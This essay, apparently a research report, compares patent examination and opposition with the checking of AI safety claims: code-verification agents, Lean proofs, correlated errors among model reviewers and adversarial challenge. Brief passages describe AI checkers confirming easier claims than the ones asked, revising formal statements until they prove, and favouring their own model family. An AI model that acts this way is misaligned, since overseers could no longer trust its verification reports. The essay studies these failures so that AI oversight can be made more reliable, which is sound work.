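Rerunning the code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 projects, but in eight of them the code didn't match the paper's claims. A reviewer who only reran the experiments would have approved all eight. ReAgent caught seven by reading the code.

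ReAgent correctly judged whether code and paper agreed in 78% of projects, but a tool that never reported a mismatch would have been right in 71%. The published scores imply that ReAgent flagged 39 projects and was right about 23, so about two in five of its warnings were false alarms. It still did far better than Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, which scored 42% with the same underlying model.

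Shen and colleagues also distinguish claims that fail a check from claims that can't be fully checked. One project reported an image-quality score of 32.24, and ReAgent got 30.66. The file that should have held the trained model contained a web page, so ReAgent could run only the last stage of the experiment. It recorded the claim as "Blocked" rather than "Mismatched". Safety reports need a similar label for results that outsiders can't check because the developer has withdrawn a model or keeps the test questions secret.

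### Freezing the claim before checking it

An AI agent that can't confirm a claim may confirm an easier one instead. Asked to check that attacks succeed less than 5% of the time, it might test only simple attacks and report that the claim holds. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) proposes a procedure to prevent this. The checking system freezes the list of claims and their wording before any tool runs. Each tool gets its own test, written from that wording and not from another tool's code, so that a mistranslation in one test doesn't spread to the others. Finally, an auditor translates each test back into plain language and compares it with the claim.

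Eigner and colleagues tried the first part of this on the claim that the largest value of *xe*⁻ˣ, for *x* of zero or more, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/*e*, or about 0.3679, so whether the claim is true depends on whether 0.37 is meant as an exact or a rounded value. The system separated these two readings before running any tests, then refuted the exact one and proved the rounded one. It left the author to choose between them.

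Safety claims can be ambiguous in the same way. "Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time" could mean that 4.7% of attempts succeeded, or that at least one attempt succeeded in 4.7% of scenarios. With ten independent attempts per scenario, a 4.7% success rate per attempt means attackers succeed at least once in about 38% of scenarios. If the checker picks a reading after seeing the data, it can pick the one that makes the claim true.

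The framework also includes a test that would expose the invented misattribution. The auditor changes one condition or piece of data that the claim should depend on, then repeats the check. If the checker still confirms 4.7% after the auditor deletes all the new model's results, the number must have come from somewhere else.

Like patent applicants, developers could be allowed to revise a claim during checking, as long as readers can see the old wording and the reason for the change.

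The evidence for the framework is thin. Eigner and colleagues demonstrated it on two short mathematical claims without running the final audit, and they have not measured how many errors it catches. The same AI wrote the tests for all three mathematical tools, so all three tests could share the same misreading of a claim.

### What the Lean check of the Riemann hypothesis established

Mathematics has the strictest way of checking that a conclusion follows. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Because this takes so many steps, people generally use software such as Lean to do it.

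On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported that Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof had 17 million lines, far too many for a person to read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) The certification rests on four checks:

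| What people checked | Error this guards against |
|---|---|
| Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib | The statement means something else |
| Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof | The code doesn't run, or runs differently elsewhere |
| Two independent tools compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's statement | The code proves a different theorem |
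| Several proof-checking programs accepted the exported proof | A step doesn't follow |

Different developers wrote the programs for the last check in different programming languages, which makes a shared bug less likely. Two of the programs have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. Sutherland (2026) also confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Without this check, the code could have assumed what it was supposed to prove.

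Software can do almost all of this, but it can't decide whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory for that. It helped that the statement was already public. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a formal version written for Mathlib more than a year before the proof appeared. Alpöge and Claude therefore had to prove a statement that other people had already fixed, much as Eigner and colleagues recommend.

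The risk is greater when an AI writes both the statement and the proof. If the only test is whether Lean accepts the code, the AI can keep revising the statement until it can be proved. Eigner and colleagues cite work by Bastounis and colleagues on such errors, including a formal estimate with *m* + 5 derivatives where the text had *m* + 4. Bastounis and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a translation into Lean is faithful. OpenAI's first formal theorem for its Yang–Mills result had a related fault.

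The code that accompanies a paper sometimes doesn't cover its main result. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, discusses the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. According to a passage from the post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, 290 of OpenAI's theorems have accompanying Lean code, but for about 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI presents one paper as a proof of Lech's conjecture, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only a corollary from that paper, so the code doesn't establish the conjecture. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, and a reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main result of every paper with accompanying code would have been mistaken.

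Few statements in a safety report could be written in a formal version. For example, a computer can confirm that a cheating rate of 0.06% is the correct ratio of two counts, but whether each counted episode was cheating depends on how a person or an AI judge interpreted it.

### OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts

The same October release shows what can happen without a formal check. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company posted papers on 372 problems on 6 October and withdrew three of the papers the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

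About 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code, but none of the three did, as Xena points out. A human reader can easily miss a wrong sign in a long calculation. Lean would have rejected the faulty step if someone had formalised that argument.

Three withdrawals in a day show how one error spreads through work that builds on it. OpenAI could withdraw the papers together because it knew which ones used the faulty construction. The number of withdrawals doesn't indicate how many of the other papers without code are wrong, because nobody could have read them all carefully in a day.

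Safety reports need a similar record of which claims depend on which results. For example, Gray Swan's mislabelled "without thinking" runs affected more than one published card. If the source of every number were recorded, Anthropic could list each table and conclusion that used those runs and correct them together.

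## Independence among examiners and among reviewing models

A checker can overlook an error no matter how good the records are. A second checker helps only by catching what the first one missed, which is less likely if both have the same habits and information. Patent offices try to avoid this problem by separating people and tasks. AI developers can use several models, but different models share many of their mistakes.

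### How the EPO separates its examiners

Since November 2023, the three examiners responsible for an application at the EPO and their line manager have reviewed every search report and written opinion before it goes to the applicant. The office encourages the examiner who does the search to consult the other two early, because they may know of other databases, technical terms or subject classes. If an invention spans several fields, the office can choose examiners from each. Early discussion probably improves the search, but it makes the later review less independent, because the reviewers helped shape what they are reviewing.

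Directorate Quality Audit, a separate unit, checks samples of both searches and proposals to grant patents. In opposition proceedings, the chair must be new to the case, and the office also replaces the other two examiners if it can. In fields with few experts, one of the original examiners may stay on.

The European Patent Office (EPO) sometimes gives up independence for consistency. When an applicant splits off part of an application into a second one, called a divisional, the EPO tries to send it to the examiners who handled the original. They already know the invention, but they may repeat an earlier mistake.

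In 2025, the auditors found no errors affecting validity in 88.8% of the grant files they checked, up from 84.6% in 2022. In 6.6% of files, they found that examiners had wrongly assessed novelty or inventive step, down from 9.5% in 2022 but still above the 5% target. In 4.6%, they found that examiners had wrongly assessed whether an amendment added new matter.

As with searches, the audit comes after the three examiners and their manager have checked the file, so all four had missed or accepted a problem in the other 11.2% of files. The EPO doesn't publish how many problems the first examiner left, so these figures don't show how much the other three contributed. They would have dealt with almost half of the problem files if the first examiner had left a problem in 20% of all files, but hardly any if the figure had been 12%.

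Because the office audits itself, its auditors follow the same guidelines as its examiners and are unlikely to object to a mistake that the guidelines encourage. The joint panels with outside patent attorneys also reviewed 36 granted patents in 2025 and found some of the same faults as the auditors. For example, examiners had let applicants take one feature from a described combination and leave out the others it belonged with. However, 36 patents are too few for a reliable error rate.

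Because the audit covers only proposed grants, it can't detect wrong refusals. Some of those are found when applicants go to the Boards of Appeal. The Boards decided 242 such appeals on the merits in 2025 and granted a patent in 41 of them, or 17%. Applicants appeal only about 8% of refusals, presumably the ones they think they can overturn, so the error rate for all refusals is probably below 17%.

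### Which examiner gets the application

A strict examiner may refuse an application that a lenient one would have granted. Since 2023, the EPO has had an internal dashboard where examiners can compare how often they raise each type of objection with anonymized figures for their colleagues. Since 2024, examiners have also reviewed one another's work in areas where practice differs. In the latest user survey, 73% of respondents rated the consistency of examination good or very good, up from 59% in the previous survey. For searches, the figure was 64%.

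Satisfaction ratings don't show how much an applicant's chances depend on the examiner, and the dashboard that might show this is internal. The EPO treats the steady share of written opinions without objections as a sign of consistency, but that share would be just as steady if half the examiners were always too strict and half always too lenient.

A better test would compare examiners who receive applications in the same field more or less at random, and would allow for luck. The EPO's grant rate for applications filed up to the end of 2019 is 57.8%. If every examiner applied the same standard and decided 100 randomly chosen applications, about 95% of examiners would have grant rates between 48% and 68%. Only a wider spread would show that the choice of examiner matters. The EPO could also give some applications to two divisions, without telling either about the other, and count how often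 they disagree.

Making examiners more alike is fairer to applicants, but it can also give them the same blind spots. A developer that uses one AI model for every review is an extreme case, because all of its reviews may share that model's blind spots.

### Context, role and model

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, distinguishes several ways in which a reviewing model can be independent. These three are the most useful for safety reports:

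- **Context:** the reviewer has not seen the conversation in which the work was produced, so the author's reasoning can't steer it.
- **Role:** the reviewer is not subordinate to the author and has no reason to defer to it.
- **Model:** the reviewer is a different model, usually from another developer.

A reviewer can have one kind of independence without the others. A fresh session of the same model has independence of context but not of model. Claude Mythos 5's review of Anthropic's draft alignment assessment lacked independence of role because Mythos 5 had also been the judge.

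Song tested model independence most thoroughly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts in Korean, then planted five errors in each, for a total of 150. Song had each document reviewed three times in each of ten ways, for a total of 900 sessions. The reviewers were Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

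Opus 4.6 scored only slightly better when it reviewed the document in a new session (F1 of 28.6) than in the session where it had written it (27.1), and the gap could easily be chance. Asking it to review the document again in the original session lowered the score to 21.7.

Reviews by two different models found more errors than two reviews by the same model. One review by Opus 4.6 in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%) and missed 65, while two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 64 (42.7%).

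The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Opus 4.6 rather than from it being a different model. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in a single review, as many as the two Opus reviews combined. On the 29 documents where Song could make the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different but weaker model than Opus 4.6, scored no higher than Opus 4.6.

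The size of the gain is also uncertain. Opus 4.6 found 56, 37 and 29 errors in its three runs, and the headline comparison uses the run with 56. With other combinations of runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors and Opus pairs between 30.0% and 42.7%, so even the worst mixed pair found more than the best Opus pair. But a program decided which errors each review had found, partly by looking for words from the Korean answer key. In the first run, Opus 4.6 wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English, so the program may have missed some of the errors those reviews identified.

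### How shared errors shrink the gain

Song's counts show that the errors Opus 4.6 missed were also harder for GPT-5.4 to find, which reduced the benefit of a second reviewer. The first Opus review missed 94 errors. GPT-5.4 found 43% of all the errors, and at that rate it would have found about 40 of those 94, but it found only 29.

The loss grows with each additional check. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, analyzes what happens when a claim must pass several checks in a row. Suppose 500 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and each check passes every correct claim and, on average, 30% of the wrong ones. In one case the checks err independently, and in the other the verdicts of any two checks on the same wrong claim have a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

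| Number of checks | Wrong claims left if errors are independent | Wrong claims left if errors are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 45 | 77 |
| 3 | 14 | 48 |
| 5 | 1 | 25 |
| 10 | 0 | 9 |

With two checks, the number left is

500 × (0.3² + correlation × 0.3 × 0.7).

A correlation of 0 gives 45, and a correlation of 0.3 gives 76.5. Three correlated checks therefore do about as well as two independent ones. Later checks are less effective because the false claims that reach them have already passed the earlier ones.

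If all models of one type accept some of the same wrong claims, extra checks by those models can never remove them. Suppose this is true of one wrong claim in ten. Then 50 of the 500 wrong claims remain after any number of checks, and at least 9% of the accepted claims are wrong. Real checkers also reject some correct claims, and Han shows that after a certain point, more checks can lower the share of accepted claims that are correct.

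Han assumed the correlation of 0.3 and tested the theory only on synthetic data. Other researchers have measured how often real models make the same mistakes.

### Different developers, similar mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, the corresponding figures were 42% and 13%.

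Models sharing wrong answers more often than random choice would predict is weak evidence that they are not independent, because people who had never met would also tend to fall for the same tempting wrong answer. The comparison between models is more informative. Models from the same developer had more similar errors, as expected, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. Developers will want the strongest models as reviewers, but those may be the least independent of one another.

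To put a number on this, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. They had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Here *r* was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2 votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and its best member on 71.8%.

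Kohli's figure for human annotators on the same pairs was 5.8 effective votes. That comparison favours the humans, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 annotators as the right answer. The annotators were divided on some pairs, so a model that disagreed with the majority was not always clearly wrong.

A panel can still be useful when its members' errors are correlated. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt checked labels for products sold online. They were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so another family added more new information than another prompt for the same model.

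Using several model families also guards against favouritism. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,312 judgements in which models from four families compared pairs of answers. It found that judges favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points after controlling for answer quality. The four families did not include Claude, but a Claude model that scores another Claude model may have a similar bias.

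### More roles or larger models

Developers can also use extra computing power to run a larger reviewer or to give the same model several roles. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on 300 real-world claims, giving every method the same evidence. In the multi-role method, two roles proposed quotations for or against the claim, and an auditor judged what each quotation established without knowing which side it was meant to support. The method gave a verdict only if a quotation passed the audit.

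| Method | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, asked once | 186 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, asked once | 156 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, majority of five answers | 196 |
| Multi-role method, 9B in every role | 164 |
| Multi-role verdict where there was one, otherwise the single 9B answer | 195 |

The larger model did worse mainly because it more often classified the evidence as insufficient. When it reached a verdict, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the smaller model. A safety reviewer might prefer the larger model, since a wrong approval can do more harm than an unnecessary query.

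Used alone, the multi-role method reduced accuracy because it gave no verdict on almost half of the claims. Used to supplement the single answer, it improved accuracy about as much as asking the same model five times, at a similar cost. Its advantage is that it gives a person a quotation to check, though Pavlíček and colleagues did not test whether the quotations justified the verdicts.

They also replaced the 27B auditor with Gemma 4 31B, from another developer. Gemma did not share fewer errors with the 27B Qwen model, although they had expected it to. Among the claims Qwen 27B had got wrong when asked once, the multi-role method gave the wrong verdict on 32 of 59 with the Gemma auditor and 24 of 52 with the Qwen auditor. On a scale where 0 means errors coincide no more often than by chance and 1 means they fall on exactly the same claims, Qwen 27B and Gemma scored 0.78, while the two sizes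 of Qwen scored 0.52.

These were small, compressed models with their reasoning switched off, and the team had developed the judge's prompt on the 9B model, so a better prompt might have helped the larger ones. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model from another company will make different mistakes. A developer could test this by planting errors in copies of a draft safety report and recording which ones each candidate reviewer misses. The best second reviewer is the one that catches the most errors the first one missed without raising too many false alarms.

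### Different evidence

Two reviewers who share only the document they are reading can still make the same mistake if the document is wrong. For example, a hundred models could have read Anthropic's system cards without discovering that Gray Swan had mislabelled some of its runs. Bara (2026) argues more generally in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that extra reports derived from one source add little or no evidence, however many agents write them.

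Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, measured the effect in a simulation. AI agents proposed actions such as restarting a job or changing access rights, some of them unsafe because the agent's data was out of date. Two checks both had to approve an action. Zheng and colleagues varied whether the second check used a different model, a separately maintained data source, or both. This is the percentage of unsafe actions that both checks approved:

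| | Same source | Independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model twice | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

A new source reduced wrong approvals by about 41 percentage points and a new model by about 11. Most of the simulated faults were in the data, which favours this result. When all the sources were faulty, two models with independent sources still approved 41.4% of unsafe actions. The advantage also disappeared in a separate test on financial tables, apparently because the models couldn't interpret the evidence. One model rejected every answer, and the other approved slightly more wrong answers with the independent source than with the shared one.

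For a safety report, independent evidence could be new test runs by another organisation. A second model that rereads the original transcripts can catch the first model's misreadings, but it can't detect a mistake in the test setup unless the transcripts show it.

### When unanimity misleads

If three independent reviewers are each wrong 10% of the time, all three will be wrong on only one claim in a thousand. Agreement between models is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviewers. Kohli's nine model judges all gave the same answer on 319 sentence pairs, and that answer was right on 90.9% of them. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99%.

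One model can repeat the same wrong answer every time it is asked. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) asked a small model each medical question eight times. On one set of exam questions, all eight answers agreed for 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On expert-level questions, 79.0% of its unanimous answers were wrong. The model had learned something false and repeated it, so taking more samples could not reveal the error.

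The researchers then had the model look for evidence against its own unanimous answers and answer again. It changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers but only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. A changed answer is therefore a useful warning, but the model kept most of its wrong answers.

Models from different developers can also all err in the same direction. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four models from three developers whether rules could be enforced by a simple automatic check or needed judgement. On regulatory texts, some models said too often that a check would be enough, and others said so too rarely. When all four agreed that a check would be enough, they were right 97.0% of the time. On rules written for an AI agent, all four said so too often, and their unanimous answers were right only 83% of the time. Rhodes therefore uses unanimity only to select candidates, then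 writes the check and tests whether its result changes when the underlying data changes.

Unanimity is more trustworthy when the reviewers have a reliable answer to compare with. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a panel of eleven models judged whether an answer about a set of images meant the same as a reference answer. People agreed with the panel on 99.1% of the conversations where it was unanimous and 94.8% where it was split. Reviewers can check a reported number against a result file in the same way, but nobody has a reference answer for whether a model is safe to release.

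A unanimous rejection can mislead too. The system in *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) worked on an open mathematical problem and accepted a proof only if three models approved it. In 10 of the 12 attempts that reached review, the Claude reviewer returned an error or an unreadable answer, which the system recorded as a rejection without alerting the operators. Those proofs would have failed even if they had been correct.

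In three of the 12 attempts, Gemini approved a claimed solution that GPT-5.4 rejected. No expert settled which model was right, but a system with Gemini as its only reviewer would have announced a solution three times. Requiring agreement was sensible, but counting a missing answer as a vote was a mistake. A developer that reports the verdict of several models should state how many of them gave one and how each voted.

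## Opposition: challenges by parties with something to lose

A competitor may lose a product if a bad claim gets through, while a patent examiner or a reviewing model loses nothing. In the pedal case, Asano's patent came up only after Teleflex sued KSR, which gave KSR a strong reason to look for earlier patents like it. Opposition lets competitors challenge a patent more cheaply than in a lawsuit, and without waiting to be sued.

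### A European opposition, step by step

Suppose the EPO has granted Shaddy a patent on the cup holder, and a rival already sells a similar ring. The rival has nine months from grant to file a notice of opposition and pay a fee. Anyone except the patent's owner may do this, without having to show that they have a stake in the outcome. A competitor who wants to stay anonymous can have a law firm file in the firm's own name.

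The notice has to state the grounds of the attack and the evidence for it. European law allows three kinds of ground:

- The invention isn't patentable, usually because it lacks novelty or inventive step.
- The patent doesn't explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to carry it out.
- The patent contains matter that was not in the application as filed.

An opponent who thinks the phrase "some way below the upper edge" is too vague has to argue the objection under one of the three grounds for opposition, because vagueness is not itself a ground.

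Opponents can have evidence that no examiner could find. For example, the maker of a textured cup holder that one shop sold for one summer may still have the invoices and a leftover sample. The opponent must prove what the shop sold and when.

Shaddy can defend the patent as granted or offer narrower claims, and owners often submit a ranked list of fallback versions. An amended claim has to respond to a ground of opposition. As during examination, it can't add matter to the original application, and it can't cover anything that the granted claim didn't. The last two rules can trap an owner. If Shaddy added a feature during examination that the original application never described, the claim can't keep the feature because it is added matter, but deleting it may broaden the claim.

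Three experienced examiners decide the case, sometimes joined by a lawyer. They normally send both sides a preliminary opinion, hold a hearing if either side asks for one, and announce the result when it ends. If they revoke the patent, it is legally void from the start in every country it covered. Each side usually pays its own costs. An appeal suspends the decision, so a revoked patent stays in force until the Board of Appeal rules.

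### Oppositions in 2025

EPO figures show that opponents attacked 2.1% of granted patents in 2025. The rate varied widely between fields:

| Field | Patents opposed |
|---|---|
| Agri-food | 8.5% |
| Materials and production | 3.7% |
| Health | 3.1% |
| Infrastructure and mechanics | 2.3% |
| Energy | 2.0% |
| Mobility and space | 1.6% |
| Electronics and physics | 1.1% |
| Digital | 0.5% |

The office finished about 2,900 oppositions that year. Standard cases took 19.1 months on average, and 51.6% of them took no more than 18 months, up from 38.1% in 2024. The EPO's *Key achievements* doesn't count cases with several opponents as standard, and these probably include many of the slowest. In a user survey reported in the EPO's *Einspruch*, 81% of respondents rated fair treatment in opposition good or very good, but only 60% were satisfied with how long it took.

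Losing parties appeal about 42% of opposition decisions. This figure is best treated as approximate, because the EPO's long-term averages imply 53% (63 appeals for every 119 opposed patents).

According to the EPO, the proportions of opposed patents that it revokes, amends and upholds have been steady for years, though its caseload dipped during the pandemic. Wilson Gunn's *Patent Oppositions at the European Patent Office* gives the 2023 figures as 38% revoked, about 32% amended and 30% upheld. If the proportions were similar in 2025, the office revoked about 1,100 patents that year.

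The Boards of Appeal are harder on patent owners than the opposition divisions are. In 6.3% of the opposition appeals settled in 2025, the Boards revoked a patent for added matter after a division had maintained it, not counting revocations for lack of novelty or inventive step. They reversed a division's decision to revoke in fewer than 2% of these appeals.

### Why these are not error rates

Opponents get about 70% of the patents they attack revoked or narrowed, but that doesn't mean 70% of all patents are faulty. An opposition costs money, so companies attack patents that block something they want to sell, and they prefer the ones they expect to beat. Mewburn Ellis' *most opposed patents of 2025* ranks patents for the heart drug Entresto and the diabetes drug Jardiance highest. Companies that could sell copies of these drugs have a lot to gain from getting the patents revoked.

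Some of the 98% of patents that nobody opposes may also be faulty. Of every 1,000 patents granted, opponents challenge 21 and get about 15 revoked or narrowed. If the 11.2% fault rate from the EPO's audits of proposed grants applied, 112 of the 1,000 would be faulty, and at least 97 of those would never be successfully challenged. The comparison is rough, since the office can correct the files it audits, and opponents win some cases with evidence that the auditors never saw.

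The difference in opposition rates between fields is also a poor measure of patent quality. Opponents challenge agri-food patents 17 times as often as digital ones, but this may only reflect how companies in those fields compete. If hundreds of patents could affect a software company, it gains little from removing one.

To estimate the real error rate, someone would have to challenge a random sample of patents as hard as a competitor would, and no competitor has a reason to pay for that.

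### Inter partes review in the United States

The main American procedure, inter partes review, has existed since 2012. Manatt's *New USPTO Director Continues IPR Shake-Up* explains that the challenger is often a company already being sued for infringement. It files a petition with the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal within the patent office, arguing that a claim is old or obvious. It may rely only on earlier patents and printed publications, so the shop's cup holder would not count unless a catalogue or similar document described it. The challenger also cannot argue that the patent's instructions are poor. A separate procedure, post-grant review, allows broader challenges, but only in the first nine months after the patent is granted.

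The EPO has to decide every admissible opposition, but the US office first decides whether to open a review. The challenger must show a reasonable likelihood of defeating at least one claim, and the office can turn down even a strong petition, for example because a court will soon rule on the same patent.

Three judges of the Board used to make this decision. In early 2025, the office's acting director, Coke Morgan Stewart, withdrew guidance that had limited discretionary refusals and began handling them centrally. One new reason for refusing was that a patent had been in force long enough for its owner to have "settled expectations". According to RPX's *PTAB Institution Rates Dropped in 2025 Amid Discretionary Denial Expansion*, the share of petitions that led to a review fell from 68% in the first quarter of 2025 to 42% in the second and 23% in the third.

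In October 2025, the new director, John Squires, took over every decision on whether to open a review. Knobbe Martens reported that the office also proposed a rule to stop challengers from attacking the same patent in several places. By February 2026, the rate at which the office opened reviews had partly recovered to about 37%, still below the October 2024 rate of about 65%, according to office figures in IPWatchdog's *USPTO Stats Show IPR Institution Rate Has Plummeted by 43%* (2026). In May 2026, Squires issued a binding decision, *Magnolia*, which treats review as an alternative to a court case rather than an addition to one.

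The office has since told the Board's judges that they will again assess whether a petition is strong enough, starting 16 November 2026 (Squires and Duffy, 2026, *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB*). The director still decides first whether to refuse a petition on other grounds. Once a review opens, a new panel takes over, so the judges who found the petition promising don't decide the case. The proposed rule was still not final in mid-October (McDermott, 2026, *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes*).

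Squires and Duffy point out that discretionary refusals fell from about 60% of petitions in June 2025 to 15% in September 2026, and they credit challengers with adapting to the new policy. But challengers may have adapted by not filing petitions that they expected the director to refuse. The refusal rate would then fall even though fewer patents were getting a second look. The number of reviews opened each month would be more informative than the percentage.

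Supporters of the restrictions complain that patent owners face repeated attacks. C4IP's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026), slides from an advocacy group, cites patent office figures showing that over 80% of reviews run alongside a court case in which the same challenger disputes the patent's validity, and that 54% of petitions are among several against the same patent. An owner who wins is protected only against that challenger and its close partners, so another company can still challenge the patent. This burdens small owners, although several petitions may also mean that a doubtful patent threatens several companies.

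### The economic case for opposition

In *Benefits and Costs of an Opposition Process*, a chapter published by the US National Academies before inter partes review existed, Levin and Levin estimate the value of a cheap way to challenge patents. In their model, one firm owns a patent that may be invalid, and another wants to sell a product that may infringe it. The firms can agree on a licence, go to court or, where the law allows, use an opposition process.

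If the two products don't compete, both firms can profit from a licence. They fight only if they disagree enough about the patent's chances:

(owner's estimate − challenger's estimate) × licence fee > both sides' costs.

The estimates are probabilities that the patent will hold. In one example, the licence fee for a valid patent is $30 million. A lawsuit costs each side $2.5 million and an opposition $500,000. The firms therefore go to court only if their estimates differ by more than about 17 percentage points, while a difference of 3 or 4 points can be enough for an opposition. If their estimates are closer than that, they sign a licence. Both may think the patent has only an even chance of surviving, but they have no reason to test it, so the public doesn't learn whether it is valid.

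If the products compete, the patent owner would rather keep the other firm out of the market, and threatening an expensive lawsuit can be enough to do that. In Levin and Levin's second example, an opposition that removes an invalid patent and lets the rival in leaves firms and customers together $29 million better off. An opposition to a valid patent wastes $1 million. They assume a 55% chance that the patent is valid, so the average gain is 0.45 × 29 − 0.55 × 1, or $12.5 million.

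The dollar figures are illustrative, but the conclusion that opposition is worthwhile depends mainly on opposition being much cheaper than a lawsuit. EPO officials told Levin and Levin that each side spent less than $100,000 on an opposition. At the time, the median American patent suit cost $1.5 million or more.

The model has only one challenger, so it leaves out free riding. If an opposition costs $500,000 and ten companies would each gain $300,000 from the end of a patent, each will wait for another to file, although together they would gain $3 million. Another argument for opposition, according to Levin and Levin, is that other inventors learn what is patentable and examiners learn about prior art. These benefits go to outsiders, so they give the challenger no reason to pay for an opposition.

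A challenger with a strong case may also settle, dropping it in return for a cheap licence and leaving the public with a bad patent. The EPO can partly remedy this, because an opposition division may continue the case after the opponent withdraws. Delay is harder to fix. An owner may wait 19 months for a decision and much longer for an appeal, and investors may stay away in the meantime. Some rivals may file partly for that reason.

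### Bringing the opponent in before grant

Before the EPO grants a patent, anyone can also send it "third-party observations", for example to point out an old ring that the examiner missed. Observations are free and can be anonymous. The sender doesn't become a party to the case and so can't take part in the hearing or appeal. A competitor may therefore save its best document for an opposition, where it can argue back. In 2024 the office studied how it handled observations and found that it needed to be more consistent. The EPO says an interim study in 2025 showed improvement after new guidance, training and checks.

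Karshtedt, in *Pharmaceutical Patents and Adversarial Examination*, proposed giving outsiders a much larger role in examining drug patents. Most patents turn out to be worth little, so a thorough contest over each application would waste money. But drug companies often patent later changes to a drug as well as the drug itself, and people can often tell in advance which of these patents will matter. They also know that the makers of cheap generic copies would want to fight those patents.

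Drug applicants also tend to rely on expert statements and test data that an examiner can't check. Courts later invalidate some of the resulting patents because the evidence was poor. Karshtedt proposes letting generic manufacturers take part in the examination, with their own experts, as soon as the office publishes the application. A successful challenger would receive a period of exclusivity, to discourage manufacturers from free riding on each other's challenges. In return, the law would limit later challenges to patents that survived.

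Israel and India already allow opposition before a patent is granted, and Karshtedt notes that most of the challenges there concern conventional drugs. His limit on later challenges is the riskiest part of the plan, because if the first challenger is incompetent or settles, a bad patent becomes harder to remove than it is now. An early contest could also delay a good patent, and customers would pay for the winner's exclusivity.

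### Who would oppose a safety claim?

A company that defeats a patent may be free to sell its product. Nobody gains anything comparable by showing that a safety report is wrong. A competing developer might win some customers, but its own reports probably rely on similar tests, so attacking the method could discredit them too. It might also prefer low standards for everyone. Business customers and insurers can lose money when a model misbehaves, but each bears only part of the loss and may wait for another to investigate. The people whom a misused model would hurt have the most to lose, but they usually can't know in advance that they will be hurt.

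Researchers and journalists have a motive to challenge claims because refuting one can earn them a reputation. They would mostly pick well-known models and surprising claims, much as opponents pick patents on best-selling drugs. If nobody has challenged a safety report, it may be correct, or it may not have interested anyone.

Safety claims meet several of Karshtedt's conditions. The important claims are easy to identify in advance, because they are the ones that keep a model below a threshold for stronger safeguards. The evidence is technical and comes from the developer that wants to release the model. But there is no equivalent of the generic drug manufacturer, a party with something to lose if the claim goes unchallenged.

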